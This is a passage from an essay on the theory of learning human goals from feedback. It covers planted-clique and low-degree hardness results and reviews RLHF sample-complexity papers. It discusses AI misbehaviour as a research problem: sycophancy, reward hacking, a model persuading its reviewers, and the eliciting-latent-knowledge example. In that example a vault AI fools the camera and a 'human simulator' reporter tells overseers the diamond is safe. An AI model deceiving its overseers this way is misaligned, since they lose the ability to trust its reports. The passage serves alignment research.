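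Suppose the hidden group has 100 people on each side. A hidden person on the right appears in slightly more than half of the lists, but the excess is only 0.00005, and the sampling error with a million lists is ten times that. Asking about ten hidden people at once gives a more detectable signal. About one random list in 1,024 includes all ten, and the hidden group raises that share by 0.0001, about three times the sampling error. But only about one in 10⁴⁰ groups of ten lies entirely inside the hidden group. As with parities, any one query can test only a small fraction of the candidates, and the proof covers every possible query, not just these two kinds.

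Researchers have also shown that other broad families of algorithms fail below √n, including some that search for larger cliques by moving randomly through the graph. The *planted clique conjecture* is that no efficient algorithm succeeds when k is below n^(½−δ).

### Sparse directions

The conjecture matters outside graph theory because theorists can use it as evidence that other problems are hard. A *reduction* converts any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so a fast algorithm for the second would give a fast algorithm for the first. Berthet and Rigollet (2013) found a reduction from planted clique to *sparse principal component analysis* (sparse PCA).

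In sparse PCA, each example is a list of noisy measurements, a few of which vary together. Suppose a developer records a million features of each answer a model writes. Most vary independently, but an unknown tendency of the model makes 100 of them rise and fall together slightly. In the standard version, the noise in each measurement has variance 1, and the data have extra variance β along a hidden direction with only k nonzero entries. The task is to find that direction.

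Berthet and Rigollet's construction starts from a two-sided table of friendships, with +1 for friends and −1 for strangers, and reverses all the signs in randomly chosen rows. Most rows are still random signs, but a row from the clique now has either +1 in all k hidden columns or −1 in all of them, so the hidden columns are correlated. This gives the table an extra variance of about k²/n along a direction with k nonzero entries. The best known efficient methods for sparse PCA need an extra variance of about k/√n when there are as many examples as measurements, and k²/n exceeds k/√n exactly when k exceeds √n. A fast method that could detect noticeably weaker directions could therefore find cliques smaller than √n. Because the table contains signs, the argument strictly applies to methods that work on a broader class of data than the standard model's Gaussian noise.

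With a million measurements, a million examples and k = 100, Wein's thresholds give a gap from β = 0.01 to β = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. If the habit adds 3 percent to the variance along its direction (β = 0.03), the data contain enough information to find it, but no known efficient method can.

### Labels that depend on one direction

Human feedback usually comes as labels, and a *single-index model* is the simplest model in which labels depend on a hidden direction. Each answer has d features, modeled as independent Gaussian variables. A hidden set of weights combines them into one score x, and the label depends only on x, possibly with noise. The learner has to find the weights.

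The difficulty depends on what the label reveals about x. Suppose x runs from terse to long-winded, and reviewers mark answers down for straying from the average in either direction. Highly graded answers then have the same average x as answers overall, because terse and long-winded answers are equally rare among them, but their x has a smaller spread. The *generative exponent* s is 1 if knowing the label changes the average of x, and 2 if it leaves that average alone but changes the average of x². Higher values mean that the label affects only subtler features of the distribution. Formally, s is the smallest degree at which knowing the label changes the average of a Hermite polynomial in x, where the Hermite polynomials are a standard family that are uncorrelated with one another under Gaussian noise. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu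 and colleagues, 2026), the label x²e^(−x²) is an example with s = 4, while a label that is a polynomial in x never has s above 2.

Chen and colleagues give a gradient-based method for training a two-layer network to find the direction from about d^(s/2) examples, or about d if that is larger. If only k of the d weights are nonzero, and k is well below √d, about k^s examples are enough. In both cases the number of examples matches a lower bound for statistical-query learners, apart from logarithmic factors.

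With a million features, 100 nonzero weights and s = 2, knowing that the direction is sparse reduces the number of examples needed from about a million to about 10,000. The 10,000 comes from a rough calculation. If the nonzero weights have equal size, each is 0.1. The correlation between the label and the square of a feature is then proportional to 0.1², or 0.01, for relevant features and zero for irrelevant ones. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 examples. For general s and k nonzero weights, the same calculation gives k^s.

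At s = 2, a learner with unlimited computation gains much more from the same prior. It needs only enough examples to identify which 100 of the million weights are nonzero, which is about k ln(d/k), or 900. Without the prior, it would need about a million examples, the same as an efficient learner, so there is a gap between the two only with the prior. At s = 4, the gap is large even without the prior, because an efficient learner needs about 10¹² examples and an unlimited one about a million. With the prior, they need about 10⁸ and 900. The prior reduces the number of examples the efficient learner needs by a factor of ten thousand, but narrows the gap only from a factor of a million to a factor of about 100,000.

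A developer could plausibly collect 10,000 grades from people, but a million would be much harder. This reduction depends on having features in which the reviewers' rule is sparse. A rule that involves 100 well-chosen features may involve all million features in another set, and the theory assumes that a suitable set has already been chosen.

A lower bound can be correct but misleading, as the history of these models also shows. Earlier bounds covered learners that use the label only by multiplying it by a function of the input. This is no real restriction when labels are yes or no, but a learner given numerical grades could also square them or transform them in some other way. For some polynomial rules, the bounds implied that the number of training examples needed would be a high power of d. Researchers then found that letting a network use each batch of examples more than once has much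 the same effect as transforming the labels, and that about d examples are then enough. The bounds still hold for the learners they cover, but those learners are weaker than ordinary networks trained with this small change.

### The low-degree method

The *low-degree method* is the most popular way to predict which of these problems are hard for every efficient algorithm. It tests whether any low-degree polynomial in the data can detect the signal.

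In the friendship graph, we write +1 for friends and −1 for strangers, multiply the three numbers for each trio of people, and add up the products. The total is a polynomial of degree 3. In a purely random graph, each product is +1 or −1 equally often, so the total averages zero, with a typical variation of about 4 × 10⁸. Every trio inside a planted clique contributes +1. A clique of 1,000 people therefore adds about 1.7 × 10⁸, or 0.4 times the typical variation, while a clique of 100 adds only 0.0004 times that variation. In general, the ratio is about (k/√n)³/√6. Patterns with more people give higher powers of k/√n, which are smaller still when k is well below √n.

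The *low-degree advantage* is the highest such ratio that a polynomial of degree at most D can achieve. If it stays bounded as n grows, no such polynomial reliably detects the signal. Theorists can often calculate it exactly, and it correctly predicts where the known algorithms for planted clique and sparse PCA stop working. Wein considers low-degree polynomials a good stand-in for the best tools available for these problems.

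Samuel Hopkins turned this pattern into the *low-degree conjecture* in his 2018 doctoral thesis. It treats polynomials of degree D as a proxy for algorithms that take about n^D steps. In the polynomial-time version, the conjecture is that if the advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above log n, (log n)^(1+c) for some c > 0, then no polynomial-time test can reliably tell planted data from pure noise.

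Hopkins attached conditions to the conjecture to rule out known exceptions. The test must still work after coin flips replace a fixed share of the data. Without this condition, Gaussian elimination would be a counterexample, because it can tell whether a system of linear equations has a solution even when low-degree polynomials detect nothing. The planted data must also look the same however we renumber the vertices, which stops anyone from hiding a message in specially chosen rows. Data without a signal must be independent coin flips. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of problems on which researchers have used the conjecture as evidence of hardness, including community detection, regression and the security of cryptographic protocols.

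### Counterexamples from codes

Buhai and colleagues disproved the general form of the conjecture, which links every degree D to a running time. They built random-looking graphs in which every polynomial up to degree close to n has an advantage of exactly zero. Under the conjecture, detection should therefore take nearly exponential time. But the graphs store the values of a hidden polynomial as in a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code from which a message can be recovered even if some data is damaged. The researchers' test guesses which few rows hold the key to the code and runs a standard decoder for each guess. This takes n^(O(log n)) steps, which is *quasi-polynomial* time, far less than predicted but still too slow to be practical.

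Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, later disproved the polynomial-time form as well. Mao's test runs in time proportional to the size of the graph and meets all of Hopkins's conditions, at least when the noise rate is low enough.

Mao gives each vertex a secret string of bits whose length is proportional to log n. A set of polynomials turns each string into a longer vector, and a random rule computes the edge between two vertices from their vectors. Mao chooses the strings so that the vectors of any small group of vertices are linearly independent, meaning that none is a sum of others. This makes any small set of edges look exactly like independent coin flips. Each term of a low-degree polynomial involves only a small set of edges, so low-degree polynomials cannot detect the hidden structure.

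The test looks at many edges together. It picks a few vertices as anchors and, for each of a larger group of other vertices, records a column of bits showing which anchors that vertex has edges to. Once the anchors are fixed, every bit is a polynomial in the vertex's secret string. The test then appends products of its bits to each column, and these are also polynomials in the string, of somewhat higher degree. A short string has a limited number of independent polynomials of a given degree, so if the test compares more vertices than that, some columns must be sums of others, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In a truly random graph, the lengthened columns are almost certainly independent. The test uses Gaussian elimination to count the independent columns (the rank) and reports a planted structure if the rank is lower than the number of columns.

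The test tolerates noise because it uses products to build long columns from few edges. Without the products, each column would have to contain at least as many edges as there are columns, and noise would damage nearly every column. When each column uses few edges and the noise rate is low enough, so many columns are undamaged that they must still be dependent, and adding the damaged columns can't remove that dependence.

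Buhai and colleagues still regard a vanishing low-degree advantage as some evidence of hardness. This seems reasonable, because both counterexamples depend on algebraic structure that their inventors deliberately built in, and nobody has found anything similar in a random graph with a planted clique. In the paper with Kunisky, Mao, who disproved the polynomial-time conjecture, describes the planted clique conjecture as widely believed. But the general rule no longer holds, so a low-degree calculation for a new model of human feedback can't settle whether the model is hard. Anyone who relies on one should also check for hidden algebraic structure.

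It is less clear that the counterexamples should change expectations about neural networks. No one has reported a network that discovers anything like Mao's test through ordinary training. A low-degree calculation may be a better guide to what training by gradient descent will achieve than to how hard the problem is.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 a more famous assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), was disproved. It concerns *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition requires at least one of up to three things to hold, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes an algorithm from 1985 that reduces this to about 1.618ⁿ, which is still exponential. Impagliazzo and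 Paturi proposed ETH in 1999, and it states that such improvements have a limit. Under ETH, there is some constant ε above zero for which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps.

Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm that, for every ε > 0, runs faster than 2^(εn) once n is large enough. The algorithm also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found its core on October 16 with no human input, and Anthropic published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An internal OpenAI model proved the same result independently. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of both algorithms as 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))). According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof about a month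 later.

The improvement is tiny in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this family gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brunner and colleagues also show that many lower bounds based on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form under the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. ETH implied, for example, that finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of an n-vertex graph takes time exponential in n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out doing this in 2^(n^0.99) steps, but it can't support the finest distinctions, such as whether an exponent must be k or k log k.

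The planted clique conjecture doesn't depend on ETH, so *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* doesn't affect it. ETH is about the hardest 3-SAT problems, while planted clique is about typical random graphs. In November 2026, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* still relied on the conjecture, together with an assumption about noisy linear equations, to build a public-key encryption system. The paper assumes that hidden cliques of size n^δ, for some δ below one half, are hard to find even for algorithms that take somewhat more than polynomial time.

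Still, the main reason to believe such conjectures is that many capable people have tried and failed to refute them. ETH had the same support for 27 years. Now that AI systems are also looking for algorithms, a long record of human failure is weaker evidence, and confidence in planted clique should probably fall a little. The importance of a refutation would depend on how small a clique the new algorithm could find. Efficiently finding cliques of √n/log n people would refute some forms of the conjecture but change few practical conclusions. If an efficient algorithm could find cliques of 40 in a million, it would close the gap between what can be found with unlimited computation and what can be found efficiently.

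### Which bounds to rely on

The lower bounds so far have very different foundations.

| Lower bound | Foundation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a large hidden parity from averages | Proof for statistical-query learners | Permanent, but Gaussian elimination gets round it when labels are clean |
| Finding a two-sided clique smaller than n^(½−δ) | Proof for statistical-query learners | Permanent, and no known efficient algorithm gets round it |
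| Finding a sparse direction from fewer than about k^s labels | Proof for statistical-query learners | Permanent within that model |
| Finding a large parity from noisy labels by any efficient method | Conjecture | Open |
| Finding a clique smaller than n^(½−δ) by any efficient method | Planted clique conjecture | Open |
| Finding a weak sparse direction by any efficient method | Reduction from planted clique | Depends on the planted clique conjecture |
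| Any problem whose only evidence of hardness is a low-degree calculation | Low-degree conjecture | The general conjecture is false, so each problem needs separate evidence |
| Solving 3-SAT and many related problems in less than exponential time | Exponential Time Hypothesis | The hypothesis is false, but many bounds survive in a weaker form |

The proofs about statistical queries are the most useful for training on human feedback, even though they cover the fewest algorithms. New algorithms can't overturn them, and training on large-batch averages is mostly covered by them. The conjectures matter more to someone designing a new learning method, or asking whether another kind of program could recover a goal that gradient descent misses. If one of the conjectures is false, some goals are easier to learn than theorists expected, but developers may still need a training method very different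 from today's to learn them.

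## Conveying human preferences through comparisons and messages

Developers often collect human feedback as comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a reviewer sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict these choices, and then trains the AI system to produce answers that score well. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, so conveying a complicated goal this way could take a great many choices. Several recent papers conclude that the amount of feedback needed can be impossibly large, which is a stronger claim than most of their theorems support.

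### Weak signals on rare inputs

Suppose an AI system answers health questions, and one question in 1,000 comes from somebody in an emergency. Two goals fit everything the reviewers have said so far and differ only on emergencies, where one favours brief answers and the other thorough ones. In emergencies, reviewers pick the right kind of answer only 55 percent of the time. On all other questions they pick brief and thorough answers equally often, so only their choices in emergencies help distinguish the two goals.

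Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyses this kind of problem. Hard inputs make up a fraction α of all inputs (here 0.001), and the labels on them lean one way by ε (here 0.05). Each time a reviewer picks the brief answer in an emergency, the odds in favour of the "brief" goal rise by a factor of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Each choice of the thorough answer lowers them by the same factor. If "brief" is the right goal, the logarithm of the odds rises with each emergency by an average of

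κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε),

where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which barely changes small numbers. For ε = 0.05, κ is about 0.02. A batch of n random comparisons contains about nα emergencies, so it supplies about nακ of this evidence. If the two goals were equally likely to begin with, a standard inequality shows that any learner picks the wrong one with probability at least ¼·exp(−nακ). Gaikwad multiplies this by γ, the average loss from pursuing the wrong goal, to get a lower bound on the learner's loss.

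Each reduction of this bound by a factor of e (about 2.7) takes 1/(ακ), or about 50,000, more random comparisons. Getting the probability of error down to 1 percent takes at least 160,000. That is a lot of comparisons, but the bound still falls exponentially with their number. In the abstract, Gaikwad instead describes the result as a need for "exponentially many samples", and adds that an oracle that flags the hard inputs overcomes this barrier.

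The bounds contain no such barrier. Since κ is close to 8ε², the lower bound requires about log(γ/4η)/(8αε²) comparisons to reduce the loss to η. Gaikwad shows that, with the oracle, log(γ/η)/(2αε²) comparisons are enough. This number has the same form as the lower bound and is at least four times as large.

The oracle does save human labels, but these formulas don't reflect that because they count every input drawn, labeled or not. A learner with the flag can ask reviewers only about emergencies and take a majority vote. Every 200 labels then reduce its error bound by a factor of e, and 921 labels bring it down to 1 percent, although the learner must screen about 921,000 questions to find that many emergencies. A learner without the flag could pool the labels on all questions, but it would have to detect an overall lean of αε, or 0.00005, which takes about 200 million labels for each factor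 of e. The flag therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of 1/α², or a million, which is large but not exponential.

Gaikwad's lower bound doesn't describe the version of this learner that lacks the flag. The bound uses only two goals with the same set of hard inputs, and anyone who could write down both goals could see where they disagree.

Real flags make mistakes. Gaikwad suggests building one by looking for inputs where a preference model predicts reviewers badly, or where two models trained on different data disagree. Suppose such a flag catches 80 percent of emergencies and also flags 1 percent of other questions. Only about 7 percent of flagged questions are then emergencies, and the learner needs about 36,000 labels for each factor of e. That is far fewer than the 200 million needed without a flag, but far more than the 200 needed with a perfect one. False alarms cause most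 of the increase over 200, but Gaikwad's bound for imperfect flags doesn't account for them because it depends only on the share of hard inputs the flags catch.

Labels that lean towards the better answer are weak but not misleading. Gaikwad's abstract compares the feedback to a broken compass, and the formal definition does reverse the reviewers' bias in one of the two cases. But it also reverses which answer is better, so reviewers favour the same answers at the same rates in both cases. Their labels therefore can't distinguish the two goals, with or without a flag, and the proof works only under the milder reading used above.

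Gaikwad's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a mistake confined to one input in 1,000 lowers the average reward by at most 0.001. The mistake matters more if an emergency is much worse than the average suggests, or if hard inputs become more common. Gaikwad shows that selecting inputs for high predicted scores raises the share of hard ones whenever the reward model tends to score them highly. A model optimized heavily against a flawed reward may therefore operate much more often on inputs where the reward is wrong.

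### How many comparisons a reward takes

When reviewers are reasonably reliable, theorists usually describe their choices with the *Bradley–Terry model*. Each answer has a hidden reward, and the chance that a reviewer prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The chance of preferring the answer with the higher reward is 73 percent when the difference is 1 and 95 percent when it is 3.

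*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to every reward changes no choice, so comparisons can show that one medical answer is better than another but not whether either is safe to send. A developer who needs to know which answers are safe has to ask for that information separately.

The number of comparisons needed depends on what form the reward can take. For a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) cites a lower bound on the loss of order d/n after n comparisons. With 1,000 features and a target loss of 0.01, that is on the order of 100,000 comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles it. A developer can also choose which pairs to show. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*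 (2026) gives a method for doing so that uses close to the fewest comparisons a lower bound allows for the particular problem, and reports more accurate reward models than earlier methods produced.

At the other extreme, the rewards may have no structure at all. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) defines an *alignment dimension*, which is to preferences what the VC dimension is to labels. It measures how many pairs of answers can have independent preferences, meaning that every pattern of choices among them fits some reward in the class. If this number is infinite, no finite set of examples is enough, because reviewers' choices on the pairs they have seen give no information about the rest.

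Real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For example, a reviewer may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can explain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that any departure from the model, however small, raises the number of random comparisons needed to rank n answers from order n log n to order n². Ignoring constants, ranking 1,000 answers would then take a million comparisons instead of about 7,000.

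The jump is less alarming than it looks. The new figure grows without limit as the departure from the model shrinks, but this matters only to a developer who insists on measuring the departure. A developer who can tolerate an error of about the same size as the departure can keep using the simple model. Even n² is polynomial, in a setting where each of the n answers has its own unrelated reward.

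### The human as a limited channel

A reviewer's feedback may also fail to convey everything they want. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models a person as a two-stage communication channel. The person first turns what they want into a judgment, then expresses that judgment as a label or message. Each stage can pass on a limited amount of information, and the tighter limit determines the capacity of the whole channel. A reviewer who skims a long report loses information at the first stage, and more time or better tools would help. A reviewer who reads it carefully but can only click "good" or "bad" loses information at the second stage, and a comment box would help.

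Cao then applies *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory. Identifying one of M equally likely possibilities takes log₂ M bits, and a receiver with fewer bits must often guess wrong. Suppose a user sends an assistant a document and asks it to "make this better". There are 1,024 things the user might mean, each with a response that succeeds for that meaning and fails for all the others. In this simple case, Cao's bound on the error rate is

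1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M,

where C is the capacity in bits. If the request conveys three bits, the assistant fails at least 60 percent of the time.

The number of training examples doesn't appear in this formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't get past the bound. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that each example has a new, randomly drawn goal and that the assistant receives only one message about it. If the user sent three independent messages about the same goal, the messages could convey nine bits, and the bound would fall to zero. Information adds up in this way when the overseers have one lasting goal, which is the usual situation in training.

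The bound is more relevant to an assistant that must act on a single unclear request. Even then, it assumes that all the meanings are equally likely and that the context gives no evidence about which one the user has in mind. But a document full of spelling mistakes makes some meanings of "make this better" much more likely than others. Training on earlier users' requests can also improve the assistant's prior by teaching it which meanings are common, although the new message still carries only three bits.

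The required capacity also grows slowly with the number of possible goals. With a million equally likely goals, succeeding 90 percent of the time requires about 17 bits. A sentence can easily carry that much, but a single comparison can't. When reviewers are as unreliable as in the emergency example, each comparison carries only about 0.007 bits. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts the usual figure at one or two bits per comparison, though two bits would require the reviewer to give more than a plain choice. It predicts that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the gap between the AI's capacity and the human's, and only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

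Cao pairs the lower bound with an upper bound on error from the same family as the Occam bound. The upper bound contains the square root of a complexity term divided by twice the number of examples. Cao limits the complexity term to at most the capacity times the number of examples, so the number of examples cancels out and collecting more of them doesn't improve the guarantee. Once a message carries about three bits, the upper bound exceeds 100 percent error and is useless. Cao emphasises that both bounds depend on the same capacity, but the range between them can include every possible error rate.

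Cao also offers an explanation of *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear. After a model has learned what it can about the goal from the feedback, further training can still improve its score by fitting the reviewers' habits, such as a weakness for flattery. This is plausible, and the mathematics separates information about the goal from information about the reviewers, but it doesn't show that a model learns about the goal first.

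### Agreeing on many objectives

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach agreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people with the same prior cannot disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. Nayebi's framework extends the line of work that began with this theorem, but does not assume a shared prior.

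The framework has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents have different information and priors, so they expect different scores. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, with probability above 1 − δ, every pair of agents agrees to within ε on the expected score for every objective.

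Nayebi proves that in some cases agents must exchange at least on the order of MN²·log(1/ε) bits, however they communicate. The bound holds even if the agents reason perfectly and have unlimited computation.

Suppose two reviewers and one AI system must agree on ten objectives to within 0.01. Then M = 10, N = 3 and log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound is about 600 bits, or 75 characters of plain text. With 1,000 objectives, the bound is about 60,000 bits, or a few pages.

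The bound grows only in proportion to M, so it becomes impractically large if the list of objectives is extremely long, for example if every state of the world needs its own objective. If 100 yes-or-no features describe a state, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, and the same three agents would need about 10³² bits. Nobody could write such a list. Nayebi describes the result as a "No-Free-Lunch" principle, under which encoding all human values is inherently intractable, but nothing in the proof suggests that human values require a list that long.

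The number of states matters more under some restrictions on how the agents communicate. Nayebi uses ν to measure the distance between the agents' priors, with ν equal to zero if they could share a prior.

| Type of communication | Lower bound, up to a constant | Three agents, ten objectives, ε = 0.01, ν = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | MN²·log(1/ε) | About 600 bits |
| Methods that don't leave the agents' beliefs much further apart than they began | MN²·(ν + log(1/ε)) | About 610 bits |
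| Gradual methods that first establish a common prior over all D states | MN²·(Dν + log(1/ε)) | About 9 million bits for a million states, and 10³¹ for 2¹⁰⁰ states |

In the last row, "gradual" means that each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor. The result also requires certain conditions on the agents' initial knowledge. Pretraining on human text might reduce ν by bringing an AI system's beliefs closer to people's, but with 2¹⁰⁰ states, ν would have to be around 10⁻³⁰ before the first term stopped mattering.

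This strong result applies to a particular way of reaching agreement, in which the agents first reconcile their beliefs about every state, including those that don't affect their objectives. The general bound doesn't contain D, so it doesn't rule out a different method that avoids most of this work.

Nayebi also gives a method that always succeeds after on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For three agents, ten objectives and ε = δ = 0.01, the second term alone is about 2 × 10¹⁴. Nayebi calls the lower and upper bounds closely matched up to polynomial terms, but in this example those terms account for the gap between a lower bound of hundreds of bits and an upper bound of hundreds of trillions of messages.

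The largest numbers are for agents with limited computation, which estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. In one example, two agents who already share a prior need to agree on a single objective to within one half, and Nayebi's formula gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound, so agreement may take far fewer steps. It applies to one method, which also requires the agents' conversation to be hard to distinguish from that of perfect reasoners.

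Nayebi proves one exponential lower bound for this kind of sampling. If two agents' priors differ only about an event with probability around e^(−D), the method needs about e^D samples to find the difference. Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough state space.

A million random samples will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-trillion event, but on an objective scored from 0 to 1, an event that rare hardly changes the expected score. Two agents can agree to within 0.01 without discovering it. Missing it is a serious problem when the event would be a catastrophe, or when a system seeks out such events because they score well. Nayebi advises concentrating on the states that matter most for safety and searching for failures deliberately, which means giving up the random sampling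 that the lower bound depends on.

Agreement is also a strange measure of success for oversight. The definition requires only that the agents' estimates end up close, so an AI system that persuaded its reviewers to adopt its own view would satisfy it. An AI system could also act on its overseer's estimates without sharing them. One overseer can send M estimates, each accurate to within ε, in about M·log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 66 bits for ten objectives at ε = 0.01. The overseer would need to send new estimates whenever the situation changed, but the two would not have to reconcile their beliefs about the whole world.

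### Small targets

Nayebi responds to the lower bounds by proposing to aim for fewer objectives. A coding assistant may need only a handful. For more general systems, Nayebi proposes *corrigibility*, meaning that the system doesn't resist people who try to correct it or shut it down. Nayebi reports finding a small set of objectives that captures this property. If that set had five objectives, the general bound for one person and one AI system at ε = 0.01 would be about 130 bits.

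A short list of objectives is easier to agree on, and people who disagree about ethics may still agree that they want to be able to turn a system off. It also leaves room for later corrections, so the overseers don't have to convey everything at the start. But shortening the list reduces M without reducing D, because it doesn't make each objective simple. Whether an action interferes with correction depends on the situation, and an AI system has to recognise interference in situations that no reviewer has considered.

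How much feedback corrigibility needs therefore depends on whether the system already has a suitable concept of interference. If it does, the feedback only has to pick out that concept from the alternatives, and by the Occam bound this takes little feedback when the prior gives the concept substantial weight. Otherwise, the reviewers have to teach the concept from examples, and counting objectives gives little indication of how many examples they need.

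### The RLHF trilemma

*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, makes the strongest claim of exponential growth in computation. Its authors argue that no RLHF system can at once represent diverse human values, resist attacks and changes in its inputs, and be trained with a feasible amount of computation, which they call the Alignment Trilemma. They claim that achieving the first two for a global population takes at least on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. With d = 50, that is about 10¹⁵ operations.

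The paper states this bound without deriving it, and its definitions suggest that the true requirement is much lower. It calls a system representative if the estimated value of its behaviour, averaged over the population, is within ε of the true average. Pollsters routinely estimate averages like this. If each person's value lies between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 18,000 people gives an average accurate to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. A sample of about 365,000 is enough to make the estimates this accurate for 2¹⁰⁰ possible behaviours at once, provided each person can value them all.

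Similarly, a system is robust if it remains acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ under a randomly drawn disturbance. For δ = 0.001, about 3,000 random tests without a failure are enough for 95 percent confidence. Sahoo and colleagues later replace the random disturbance with the worst possible one, which makes the problem much harder. Their full formula also has n in the denominator, and elsewhere in the paper n is the population size. If n means the same thing here, larger populations would be easier to represent, contrary to the paper's argument.

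Exponential growth in the feedback required would make sense if human values had almost no structure. Suppose 50 yes-or-no features describe a context, such as whether the user is a child or whether the topic is medical. If the right behaviour for each combination of features were unrelated to the right behaviour for the others, reviewers would have to consider all 2⁵⁰ combinations separately. This is the oatmeal problem with every possible rule allowed. If instead each feature has its own effect and each pair can also have a joint effect, 1,276 numbers describe the whole rule. Allowing joint effects for every group of three features raises this to about 21,000.

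People's values surely have some structure. Nobody has formed 10¹⁵ separate opinions, yet people readily judge new situations, so they must be applying something more compact. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulty. They recommend research into structured models of value that would replace 2^d with a power of d, so in effect they accept that the exponential isn't inherent in the problem.

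Their practical complaint is more convincing. They report that developers typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons from reviewers with similar backgrounds, and that the resulting models favour majority opinions. In their example, reviewers in San Francisco like a direct answer that reviewers in Tokyo find rude. Collecting more labels from San Francisco won't reveal this disagreement, but a modest number from Tokyo would. Averaging the two groups' preferences doesn't solve the problem either, because a system can estimate the average correctly and still treat the minority badly. The paper's own definition of representativeness would allow this. Sahoo and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Chakraborty and others that a single reward can't capture such conflicting preferences. A reward that also depends on who is asking could capture them, but the system would have to learn some additional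 effects.

This kind of structure limits the number of examples a learner needs, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner can find the rule in a reasonable time. A parity of ten features, for example, has a very short description but is hard to find from averages. To argue convincingly that human values are exponentially hard to learn, one would have to show that they resemble a parity or some other rule that is compact but hard to find. The trilemma paper doesn't attempt this.

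## Training a model to report what it knows

An AI system may compute things that never appear in its answers but might change reviewers' verdicts if they knew about them. One remedy is to train the system to answer questions about what it has worked out, so that reviewers can ask before they judge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why ordinary feedback might not achieve this. "Latent" knowledge affects the system's computation but doesn't appear in its normal output.

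### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault that guards a diamond. The AI system that operates the vault contains a *predictor*, a network that takes the camera's video so far and a proposed action sequence, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos rate well. People judge by the video because many action sequences are too complicated for them to follow. A sequence that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one therefore gets the highest rating.

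To predict that video, the predictor must somehow represent the picture in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as videos in which a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly when the tampering is too clever for them to notice.

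Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's position and picks the description that fits. A *human simulator* computes what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions alone. When a picture covers the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

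In the training cases people reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give identical answers. Each label is therefore equally likely under both, and no number of labels changes the odds between them. The rare emergencies in the previous section supplied a little evidence about the intended goal, but here the labels supply none, so the translator is not identifiable from them.

Mistaken labels favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. Suppose the learner assumes that labels match the target 99.9 percent of the time. Each label on which people are predictably wrong then favours the simulator by a factor of 999, so two such labels roughly cancel a million-to-one initial preference for the translator. Christiano and colleagues suggest precautions such as penalising only answers that people confidently reject and rechecking labels that unusually influence the result. They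 consider label errors easier to deal with than the tie that remains when every label is right.

### Better labels

A label can distinguish the translator from a reporter that simulates an observer if the label is correct in a case that would fool the observer. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and a human operator deliberately exploits one of them. An observer who happens to check three others sees nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the label, only the translator's answer will match it.

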